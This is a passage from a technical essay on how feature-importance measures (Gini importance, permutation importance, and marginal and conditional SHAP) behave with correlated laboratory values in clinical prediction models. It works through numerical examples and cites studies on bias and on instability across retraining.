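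In the creatinine and urea tree from the previous section, 167 of the 1,000 patients die, so the impurity before the first split is 2 × 0.167 × 0.833 = 0.2782.

- The creatinine split creates a group of 700 with a 5% risk (impurity 0.095) and a group of 300 with a 44% risk (impurity 0.4928). The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.095 + 0.3 × 0.4928 = 0.2143, so creatinine gets a drop of 0.0639.
- The urea split divides those 300 into 60 patients with a 20% risk (impurity 0.32) and 240 with a 50% risk (impurity 0.50). The weighted average is 0.464, a drop of 0.0288. Only 30% of patients reach this split, so urea gets 0.3 × 0.0288 = 0.0086.

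After rescaling, creatinine has 88% of the importance and urea has 12%.

### Features with many possible cut points

A useless feature still lowers impurity a little, because any two groups of patients differ slightly by chance. For one fixed cut in a group of n patients, this drop averages 2p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion with the outcome. But the algorithm keeps the best available cut, which favours a creatinine feature with perhaps a hundred possible cuts over a yes/no drug flag with only one. If a drop of a certain size has a 5% chance of occurring at one useless cut, it has a 64% chance of occurring at one or more of 20 independent cuts. Neighbouring cuts on a laboratory value divide patients in similar ways, so the real advantage of having more cuts is smaller than this.

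In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured this bias in simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases, a yes/no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. An algorithm can divide four unordered categories into two groups in seven ways, and 20 categories in 524,287 ways.

When no feature carried any information, Gini importance still strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, on average over 1,000 runs. When the two-category feature was made informative, with an outcome rate of 30% in one category and 70% in the other, its average Gini importance was only slightly higher, and the measure failed to identify it as informative.

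Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values, did better. Its average was close to zero for the useless features, but it varied most from run to run for the feature with 20 categories, so a single analysis could still rank that feature first. The table shows how often the informative feature ranked first, which would happen 20% of the time by guessing.

| Outcome rates in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with unbiased splits |
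|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 23.4% | 36.5% |
| 40% and 60% | 49.7% | 72.8% |
| 35% and 65% | 77.0% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 95.6% | 99.4% |

The forest in the last column chooses each splitting feature with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, and it grows each tree on a sample drawn without replacement. Standard forests draw with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all, which exaggerates chance patterns. The biased splits also made the standard forest predict less accurately. In the 30% and 70% setting, it misclassified 40.3% of new cases, compared with 33.8% for the alternative forest and 30% for the best possible rule.

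Health record datasets are far larger than 120 cases, and most of their many-valued features are ordered numbers, which have fewer possible splits than unordered categories. Near the top of a tree, a drug flag with a strong effect will therefore easily score higher than chance splits on those features. The bias matters more for weak features and for splits further down the tree.

### Scores from the training patients

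The chance drop of 2p(1 − p)/n is larger in small groups, but Gini importance multiplies it by the group's share of the patients, which cancels the effect of group size. With 1,000 training patients, a chance split adds about 2p(1 − p)/1,000, whether it divides 500 patients or 20. If the groups are as mixed as the whole sample, that is 0.00028 per split, and 31 such splits would match urea's score of 0.0086. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure can easily contain that many. Li and Wang (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a bound on the expected bias for useless features and showed that this bias is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones.

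*Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows the bias in Gini importance on real data. It trains a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, after adding a column of random numbers and a column of three random categories. The forest correctly classifies every passenger in the training set but only 81.4% of the held-out passengers. Gini importance ranks the random numbers among the most important features. Permutation importance on the held-out passengers puts both random columns near zero and ranks sex and ticket class highest.

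*Unbiased variable importance for random forests* points out that random forests' reputation for resisting overfitting applies only to their predictions. Averaging hundreds of trees cancels out much of the noise in a predicted risk, but impurity drops are never negative, so the noise in them adds up.

Two corrections to Gini importance keep most of its speed. Li and Wang recalculate the score using each tree's out-of-bag patients, those not used to train it. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a corrected score that is not biased by a feature's number of categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original. Neither correction was designed for correlated features, which cause a different problem.

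### Correlated features share the credit, or one takes it

If the 5% risk holds at both levels of urea, then in the equivalent tree that splits on urea first, the urea split lowers impurity by 0.0481 and the creatinine splits lower it by a combined 0.0244. Urea's share of the importance rises from 12% to 66%, because the feature that is split on first gets credit for the information the two features share.

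In a forest, the order depends on how many features the algorithm considers at each split. If it always considers both creatinine and urea, creatinine is chosen for the first split and keeps its 88%. If it considers only one of them, picked at random, half the trees start with urea, and the average shares become 61% and 39%. Random forests normally consider a random subset of features at each split. This tends to spread importance more evenly over correlated features, as scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* explains. With larger subsets, a few features can receive the importance of the whole group, leaving the rest with low scores. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls this effect masking. Urea may therefore have a low score only because creatinine was also available.

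Correlation can also raise the importance score of a feature that has no effect of its own. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome that depended on some of twelve features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0 for the next four and 0 for each of the last four.

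When the algorithm considered several features at once, the trees chose the fourth feature for their first split more often than the fifth and sixth, even though the fourth had no effect on the outcome and the other two had strong effects. This happened because the first split depends only on how each feature relates to the outcome by itself. The fourth feature's covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, while the fifth's has a magnitude of 5. Most of this advantage disappears further down a tree, where earlier splits have usually accounted for the features that matter, but some preference for the correlated features with small or zero coefficients remained.

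### A score can fall when the model relies more on the feature

Lundberg and colleagues found a problem that occurs even without noise or correlation, using the fever-and-cough tree with which they tested people's intuitions. A quarter of the patients have both symptoms and a risk score of 80, and everyone else scores 0. The tree splits on fever first. They then changed the model by adding 10 points for anyone with a cough. Because cough now matters more, the new tree splits on it first.

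For a numerical outcome, gain is the drop in variance. (Gini impurity is twice the variance of a yes/no outcome.) In the original tree, fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800. In the new tree, fever's gain is 800 and cough's is 625. Cough's score has fallen below fever's even though the new model relies more on cough than the original did.

This happens because the model combines the symptoms. Fever is not very informative until the tree has split on cough, so the lower split separates the cases most and receives most of the importance. In the creatinine and urea tree, the features carry overlapping information, so the upper split benefits instead. The final scores alone don't show which of the two effects produced them.

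SHAP values do not have this problem here. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35 and fever's stays at 30. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that gain is not a reliable measure of global importance, and that SHAP and permutation importance are consistent. But SHAP's consistency guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares two value functions, and path-dependent TreeSHAP's value function also depends on the tree's layout.

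### Permutation importance and impossible patients

Permutation importance is the usual alternative. The analyst measures the model's error on a set of patients, shuffles one feature's values among them, runs the same model again and records how much the error rises. The method works for any model, and when computed on held-out patients, it does not inflate the importance of features the model has overfit. In the creatinine and urea example, shuffling creatinine raises the mean squared error of the predicted risks by 0.0435 on average, and shuffling urea raises it by 0.0166.

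But shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome. In the example, 60 patients have high creatinine and low urea, and shuffling urea raises that number to about 207. In a real table, shuffling can produce impossible rows, such as one where the day's highest creatinine is below the last one measured that day. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy, which the method would test on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

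A model's output for such rows depends on how it extrapolates, since no training patient resembled them. Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences with ten simulated features whose true coefficients they knew. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

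Correlated features can also receive importance scores that are too low. In scikit-learn's example with breast cancer data, a random forest is about 97% accurate, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012. Every feature looks unimportant because, when one is shuffled, the others supply nearly the same information.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that SHAP has the same extrapolation problem. This is true of marginal SHAP, which evaluates the model on hybrid patients, but not of well-estimated conditional SHAP.

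### Conditional permutation and its cost

Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008 to shuffle a feature only among similar patients. For each tree, their method works as follows:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag patients.
2. Find the other features that correlate with the one of interest, and collect the cut points that the tree uses for them.
3. Use these cut points to divide the patients into cells.
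4. Shuffle the feature within each cell and measure the accuracy again.

A feature's importance is the average loss of accuracy over all the trees. In a twelve-feature simulation, this measure brought the scores of the two strong correlated features almost level with those of the two strong independent ones. The useless fourth feature still scored too high, but by much less than with ordinary shuffling.

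In the creatinine and urea example, conditional permutation shuffles urea only among patients with the same creatinine level, and vice versa.

| Measure | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|
| Gini importance, creatinine split first | 0.0639 | 0.0086 |
| Gini importance, urea split first | 0.0244 | 0.0481 |
| Permutation importance | 0.0435 | 0.0166 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.0244 | 0.0086 |

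Each conditional score equals the Gini importance that the feature gets when it comes last, because both measure what the feature adds once the other feature is known. Two near-duplicates, such as creatinine and a filtration rate calculated from it, can therefore both score close to zero even if the model would be useless without the pair. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling such features together and then retraining.

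Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, argue that neither kind of score is the true one. A hospital that can afford only one of two new screening tests needs to know how well each predicts the disease by itself. If it already uses an established test, it needs to know what each new test would add.

Conditional permutation has considerable practical drawbacks. Early software was slow on large samples and sometimes ran out of memory. Debeer and Strobl's version was more than ten times faster on a dataset with 310 cases, but the method remains slower than ordinary permutation or Gini importance. If the cells become too small, shuffling changes almost nothing and every score approaches zero. The software picks related features by significance test, so in a large sample it includes even weakly correlated ones. It also cannot handle missing values, which are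 very common in health records, so the analyst has to fill them in first.

Other ways to avoid impossible patients also have drawbacks. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert back. The new rows match the real distribution if the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula. Retraining the model without a feature avoids artificial rows, but it requires a new model for every feature. It also measures what information the feature adds to the data rather than how much the original model relied on it, because the new model can learn to use urea where the old one used creatinine.

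### No direction, and no individual patient

Gini importance has no sign. The impurity 2p(1 − p) is the same for a death rate of 20% as for one of 80%, so swapping the labels for death and survival would leave every score unchanged. A high score for creatinine does not show whether the model links more deaths to high values, low values, or both.

Gini importance also gives each feature only one score for the whole training set. In the creatinine and urea tree, urea's 12% applies equally to the 700 patients with low creatinine, for whom the tree never uses urea, and to the 300 for whom urea can change the predicted risk from 20% to 50%. Permutation importance, in its usual form, has the same two limits.

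SHAP, by contrast, gives each feature a signed value for each patient. Lundberg and colleagues illustrated the advantage of this with a survival model for 9,932 people from a US health survey, with up to 20 years of follow-up. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect on predicted risk only for the minority of people with high readings, and the effect was stronger in younger people. A single importance score would not have shown either pattern.

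## How correlated laboratory values change SHAP attributions

The creatinine and urea tree gave three different sets of attributions for the same prediction because the two tests were correlated. For a linear model with two inputs, a short formula gives the exact difference between marginal and conditional SHAP values and explains some odd results in clinical papers.

### Two tests in a linear model

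Suppose a model computes a risk score from two laboratory tests:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Both values are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The tests have a correlation of r. The average score, v(none), is b₀ in both versions of SHAP.

Marginal SHAP draws the unknown test's value from other patients regardless of the known test's value, so the unknown value averages 0. This gives v(1) = b₀ + b₁x₁ and v(2) = b₀ + b₂x₂. Test 1 contributes b₁x₁ whether it is added first or second, so its SHAP value is b₁x₁.

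Conditional SHAP estimates the unknown test's value from the known one. If the two tests jointly follow a normal distribution, this estimate is r times the known value, where r is their correlation.

- With only the first test known, v(1) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂rx₁.
- With only the second known, v(2) = b₀ + b₂x₂ + b₁rx₂.
- If the first test comes first, it adds b₁x₁ + rb₂x₁.
- If it comes second, it adds b₁x₁ − rb₁x₂, because the second test has already received credit for what it predicts about the first.

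The average of the last two lines is the first test's conditional SHAP value:

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

Rozenfeld (2024) gives the same formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. The term after the plus sign moves attribution from one test to the other, so their total is the same in both versions.

The table applies the formula to a patient who has a value of 2 on both tests, with r = 0.9.

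| Coefficients (b₁, b₂) | Marginal credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 0.65 and 0.35 |

In the first row, the model does not use the second test, yet conditional SHAP gives it almost half the credit. In the second row, the versions agree despite the high correlation because the credit transferred between the tests cancels out. In the third row, the second test's attribution changes sign. A higher value on that test lowers the score if the first test stays the same, but patients with high values on the second test usually have high values on the first too, and so have above-average scores.

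The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead when the marginal and conditional versions agree on it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of predicting diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates a patient has eaten. A large breakfast raises glucose even in someone without diabetes, so at a given glucose level, more carbohydrates make diabetes less likely. Carbohydrates therefore get negative SHAP values, and a careless reader might conclude that they protect against diabetes. Statisticians call this pattern suppression. With coefficients of 1 for glucose and −0.5 for carbohydrates, a correlation of 0.5 and values of 2 on both, the formula gives carbohydrates −1 in the marginal version and −0.25 in the conditional one. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning*, which used blood counts and demographic data, warns readers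 not to interpret the SHAP values of its correlated features, including their signs, as physiological effects.

### Patients who could not exist

The marginal result in the table's first row, 2 and 0, matches the model's formula, but the software computes it using many unrealistic patients. It sets every background patient's first value to 2 and keeps their original second value. Half of these altered patients have a second value below 0. Among real patients with a first value of 2, the second value averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so only about one in 55,000 would have a second value below 0.

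This does no harm in a linear model with the stated formula, but a forest or a neural network has to extrapolate, as it does for the shuffled rows in permutation importance.

Some hybrid records are impossible, not just rare. Laboratories calculate the estimated filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, so a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 5 mg/dL has a rate of about 12 mL/min/1.73 m². Marginal SHAP pairs that creatinine with filtration rates from the whole background sample, most of which may be normal. If some trees in a boosted model split on creatinine and others on filtration rate, a hybrid with a normal rate gets the output for kidney failure from some trees and the output for healthy kidneys from others. The model adds these outputs into a prediction that matches no possible patient, and SHAP uses that prediction to calculate the attributions for real patients.

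In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features that normally agreed with each other. In 1% of the records, the first five features contradicted the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a tree method for finding unusual records, identified these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation would give the five largest SHAP values to the five contradictory features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

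The marginal version failed because splicing two normal records together breaks the correlations that the detector checks, so many spliced records look like outliers themselves. A hospital would face the same problem if it used SHAP to explain software that flags mislabelled blood tubes by checking whether their results fit together. Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional values by sampling from the exact distribution of their artificial data, but no hospital knows the exact distribution of its patients' results.

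Hybrids also make it possible to hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal credit for sex fell to zero while the conditional credit stayed about the same. A company could presumably do this with ethnicity in a clinical model, and ethnicity would then no longer appear to matter in a marginal SHAP chart.

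Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that conditional SHAP limits this problem. If two models never differ by more than one percentage point on any patient who could exist, no conditional SHAP value can differ between them by more than two points. Marginal SHAP has no such limit because it also evaluates the models on hybrid patients, where their predictions may differ by any amount.

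### Credit for a test the model never uses

Conditional SHAP avoids evaluating the model on impossible combinations of laboratory values, but it can assign an attribution to a test the model does not use. In the first row of the table, it attributes 0.9 to the second test, whose coefficient is zero. Correcting an error in that test's result would not change the patient's score.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* demonstrates this with data from NHANES, a US health survey. The researchers trained a linear model (AUROC 0.772) to predict death within five years for 25,535 people, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit. When the researchers included BMI among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it substantial credit, because BMI is correlated with features the model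 does use, and gave the other features less.

An analyst can therefore change a conditional SHAP ranking by adding columns the model never received. This can be useful when a hospital has removed ethnicity from a model, because conditional SHAP can reveal whether other features still carry information about ethnicity into the predictions. The researchers acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

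The marginal SHAP values from the same model also need careful interpretation, because they link a wider waist and higher systolic pressure to lower predicted mortality. These links may accurately reflect the coefficients of a model that also contains age, but they would be a poor basis for medical advice.

Conditional credit also depends on the patient population. In the first row of the table, the unused test's credit is rb₁x₂/2, which equals r for this patient. If the correlation between the tests is 0.5 at another hospital, the credit falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although the model and the patient's results are the same. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which conditional values are sensitive to changes in the distribution of the features, while marginal values are sensitive to the model's behaviour outside that distribution.

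Conditional SHAP values also require the conditional distribution of the features, which is seldom known (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*). In simulations with a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* found that conditional estimates converged more slowly as correlations rose. They are therefore hardest to compute when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice of SHAP version tends to matter most.

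According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), shapr and xplainfi, two packages that compute conditional importance, do not supply confidence intervals with established guarantees. Without such intervals, a reader who sees conditional scores of 0.9 and 0.7 for two laboratory tests may have no good way to judge whether the difference is real.

### Two equivalent trees with different rankings

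Path-dependent TreeSHAP, like marginal SHAP, gives zero to a feature that no tree uses. But its rankings can depend on the order of the splits, as they did for the creatinine and urea tree. The counterexample in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows how this happens even when there is almost no basis in training for choosing one order over another.

In simplified form, the example has two features, A and B, that can each be low or high:

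| A | B | Share of the data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 33% | 2.03 |
| High | Low | 1% | 2.03 |
| Low | High | 27% | 1.00 |
| High | High | 39% | 2.00 |

One tree splits on B first and then, where B is high, on A. The other splits on A first and then on B. The two trees make identical predictions for every data point. The first split leaves a variance of 0.160 in the B-first tree and 0.158 in the A-first tree, so small changes in the training data could determine which tree the algorithm grows.

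Consider a data point where A is low and B is high. Its prediction is 1.00, which is 0.740 below the average of 1.740.

In the B-first tree:

- If only A is known, the method weights both branches of the first split by their shares. This gives 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1.00 = 1.350.
- If only B is known, the data point goes to the high-B side. The average there is (0.27 × 1.00 + 0.39 × 2.00) / 0.66 = 1.591.

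In the A-first tree:

- If only A is known, the data point goes to the low-A side. The average there is (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1.00) / 0.60 = 1.567.
- If only B is known, the method weights both branches of the first split. This gives 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 2.00 = 1.400.

The Shapley formula turns these into the following credits:

| Method | v(A) | v(B) | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
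| Path-dependent, B-first tree | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, A-first tree | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

A appears about twice as important as B with the B-first tree, but B appears about 1.6 times as important as A with the A-first tree.

The error does not always go in one direction, so a reader who has only the SHAP chart cannot tell which way the tree's layout has shifted the ranking. Frye and colleagues found what looks like a consistent direction in a random forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values but gave more credit to the most predictive drug and somewhat less to the others, which they attribute to trees splitting on strong predictors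 early. The creatinine and urea tree fits this pattern, but in the counterexample, each tree gives more credit to the feature it splits on second.

### The case for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal SHAP is the right definition, and that SHAP's developers were wrong to present it as an approximation to the conditional version. The paper distinguishes a patient's actual creatinine from the creatinine entry that the software passes to the model. We may not know what causes what inside the patient, but the entries certainly cause the output, because the software computes the output from them. To find the effect of an entry, you change it and leave the other entries as they were, which is what marginal SHAP does.

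In their main example, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between two identical features, although the model uses only one of them. On this view, conditional values are the wrong quantity to compute, so estimating them more accurately, as Aas and colleagues do, doesn't correct the attributions.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, a conditional SHAP value averages the attributions from two incompatible causal accounts. In the first row of the coefficient table, if the first test affects the second, the first should get all 2 points. If the second affects the first, the second should get 1.8 and the first 0.2. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional values, 1.1 for the first test and 0.9 for the second. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation.

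This is a good reason not to interpret the 0.9 causally, but defenders of conditional SHAP do not have to interpret it that way. Frye and colleagues describe it as the model's dependence on the information in a feature. Rozenfeld also attributes the hybrids to sparse data or poor extrapolation, practical problems that analysts can at least partly fix. That seems optimistic for creatinine and filtration rate, since no amount of data will include a patient whose filtration rate contradicts the formula used to calculate it.

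The argument for marginal SHAP is strongest when someone is checking a model. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off and a nurse suspects that someone entered the patient's urea in the wrong units. If the model does not use urea, marginal SHAP gives it an attribution of zero, and the nurse can look elsewhere. Conditional SHAP might give urea a nonzero attribution because it is correlated with values the model does use, and the nurse might then recheck a result that cannot have triggered the alert.

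Marginal SHAP can be awkward to use when one entry is calculated from another. If a creatinine value is wrong, the filtration rate estimated from it is wrong too, and correcting the mistake changes both. Rerunning the model with both entries corrected measures the effect on its prediction, which neither feature's SHAP value does.

### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues instead ask what you would expect the model to predict if you knew only some of a patient's results. The conditional expectation is the answer with the smallest average squared error. They warn that assuming the results are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

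This question comes up in hospitals whenever results arrive at different times. Suppose the second test in the first row has come back at 2 and the first is still pending. The doctor should expect a final score 1.8 above average, because the first test will probably be high too. The marginal value function predicts an average score, which is a bad guess for this patient.

Frye and colleagues add that when a model predicts perfectly, conditional SHAP shows how informative each feature is about the outcome. They tested this on the drug-use data by training a forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measuring how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values from the original forest. They could estimate the conditional averages directly from the data because there were only ten yes-or-no features. This would not work with a hundred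 laboratory features.

In their second example, which resembles a medical record, disease severity and treatment intensity rise together, and at a given severity, more treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. They scored each feature by its share of the model's accuracy rather than by mean absolute SHAP. Marginal SHAP gave treatment a negative share, as if it made the predictions worse, because the hybrids include too many rare combinations, such as intensive treatment for mild disease. Conditional SHAP gave it a positive share, which better reflects its predictive value but doesn't show whether treatment helps patients.

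Conditional SHAP is less helpful for deciding whether to stop ordering a test. In the two-test example, the second test moves the expected score by 1.8 if it is the only result available and by nothing if the first is already known. A hospital would want one of those numbers, depending on whether it also orders the first test, but conditional SHAP gives their average, 0.9.

### Choosing by purpose

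*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tries to settle the dispute with one experiment for each side. In the first, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

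This result is close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how far the log-odds move when the analyst sets that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal SHAP measures how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs, but it doesn't show that applicants could make those changes, or that they would be less likely to default if they did.

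In the second experiment, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at every point in the ranking, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. This is a fairer test because the researchers knew which genes affected the response. The result supports using conditional SHAP to find candidates for further study, such as possible blood markers of sepsis. But conditional SHAP doesn't show which of several correlated markers matters, because it spreads credit over useful and useless ones alike.

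Their position seems right to me on the narrow question of which calculation to use. But researchers often use one SHAP chart both to check the model and to discuss risk factors. A paper that does both needs a chart from each calculation.

Researchers also can't choose between SHAP variants by asking users which explanation is easiest to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each unknown feature separately from its own distribution. This also breaks the correlations among the unknown features, so it produces even more implausible combinations of values than ordinary marginal SHAP.

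### The claim that SHAP is immune to multicollinearity

Some health researchers believe that correlated features don't affect SHAP at all. In *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*, Treister-Goltzman (2025) used city-level data, not patient records, to predict rates of low birth weight in 35 cities from 33 possible predictors. The paper acknowledges that some of these, such as poverty and crime, could be highly correlated, and that this multicollinearity strongly affects regression coefficients. It argues that its SHAP importance ranking is "invulnerable" to multicollinearity because SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can join the model.

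Correlation changes SHAP attributions through the value function, not through the averaging that follows. In the two-test example, marginal and conditional SHAP average over the same two orders, but marginal SHAP gives the unused test 0 and conditional SHAP gives it 0.9.

Correlated features can also change SHAP values by changing the fitted model. Two of the four models that the paper explains, the lasso and a best-subset regression, are linear. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average, so when multicollinearity changes the coefficients, it also changes the SHAP values. The best-subset model kept violent crime and dropped poverty, so poverty's marginal SHAP value in that model must be zero. Poverty was among the influential predictors in the other three models, even though all four predicted about equally well. The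 disagreement matters because the paper uses its rankings to suggest public health measures.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026) are more accurate when they warn, in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and filtration rate, or between systolic and mean arterial pressure. The exact division is fixed once someone has chosen the model, the value function and the patients who supply the replacement values. It is arbitrary in that papers often don't justify these choices, and training could have produced a different, equally accurate model.

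Other clinical papers handle the problem more carefully. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* published the correlations between its vital signs alongside the SHAP results. Readers can then see which attributions they should not compare, although the attributions themselves are not corrected. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* went further because it needed to find which measure of body size best predicted poor physical function. It concluded that correlation prevented a clean comparison of their SHAP values, so it added BMI, waist circumference and two waist ratios one at a time to a model with age and sex, and compared the gains in AUROC.

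## How attributions change when the model is retrained or replaced

When features are correlated, many models can predict almost equally well while using their inputs differently. A hospital that retrains a model may therefore get nearly the same predictions with different SHAP attributions.

### Three models with the same prediction

Suppose two standardised laboratory tests have a correlation of 0.98, and three linear models combine them with different coefficients. The table shows the SHAP values for a patient who scores 2 on both tests.

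| Coefficients | Score above average | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1.02 and 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 and −1 | 2 | 4 and −2 | 1.06 and 0.94 |

All three models give this patient the same score, but someone reading the marginal SHAP values would think the second test was irrelevant in the first model, harmful in the second and protective in the third.

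The models also give other patients nearly the same scores. Any two models' scores differ by a multiple of the gap between the patient's two test values, and that gap has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The first and third models' scores typically differ by about 0.2, which is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 1.

A small training set is not enough to tell which model is right. Suppose the true outcome is the first test's value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the correct coefficients are 1 and 0. A linear regression on 100 patients estimates the sum of the two coefficients with a standard error of about 0.1, but their difference with a standard error of 1. The true difference is 1. The second model's difference is 0, which is one standard error too low, and the third's is 3, which is two standard errors too high. Chance could produce either.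 With 10,000 patients, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.1, which is small enough to rule out both models.

The conditional SHAP values hardly change between the models because each test nearly determines the other, so they share the credit. The values therefore credit the second test even though the outcome depends only on the first. The ranking can still flip. A model with coefficients of 0 and 1 would have conditional values of 0.98 and 1.02, the reverse of the first model's order.

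Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version of this problem and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They call a feature ranking faithful if it matches what the trained model relies on, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it has no ties. If one good model relies more on creatinine and another relies more on urea, a faithful and complete ranking has to change from one to the other, so it cannot be stable. The proof doesn't show how often good models disagree in practice.

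Experiments can measure how SHAP attributions change when a model is retrained or replaced, but they need to separate the effects of the random seed, the patients in the training set, the type of model, and sampling error in SHAP itself.

### The random seed

The seed determines the chance choices software makes during training. In a neural network, these include the starting weights and often the order of the training patients. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, tested the effects of both using health records. For each task, they trained ten networks with different seeds and ten with different training orders, keeping the same split between training and test patients.

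A 2022 study used a logistic regression trained to guess which of two networks a set of SHAP values came from. *Agree to Disagree* (2021), by the same researchers, introduced this test. If the guesses are right half the time, the consistency score is 1, and if they are always right, it is 0.

Networks that predicted death from MIMIC-IV records had a consistency of 0.024, which means the logistic regression picked the right network about 99% of the time. Networks that used Saudi hospital records to predict high HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, had a consistency of 0.59, which means it picked the right network about 71% of the time.

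Some of the differences in explanation among the MIMIC-IV networks may come from differences in their performance, since their AUROC averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.028. This is less of a concern for the Saudi networks, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point.

The consistency score also measures how easily the explanations can be told apart, not how much they differ. If creatinine's attribution were always slightly higher in one network than in another, the logistic regression could tell the two networks apart perfectly, even though the difference would be too small to matter to a doctor. The score can also miss large changes. In the three-model example, each test's marginal SHAP values average zero across patients in every model. A logistic regression relies mainly on differences in averages, so it would do little better than guessing,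 and the models would look almost perfectly consistent.

In their earlier study, Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 0.33 for networks detecting fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Support vector machines, an older type of model, scored 0.94, but only on images of handwritten digits, which is weak evidence of how stable they would be on health records.

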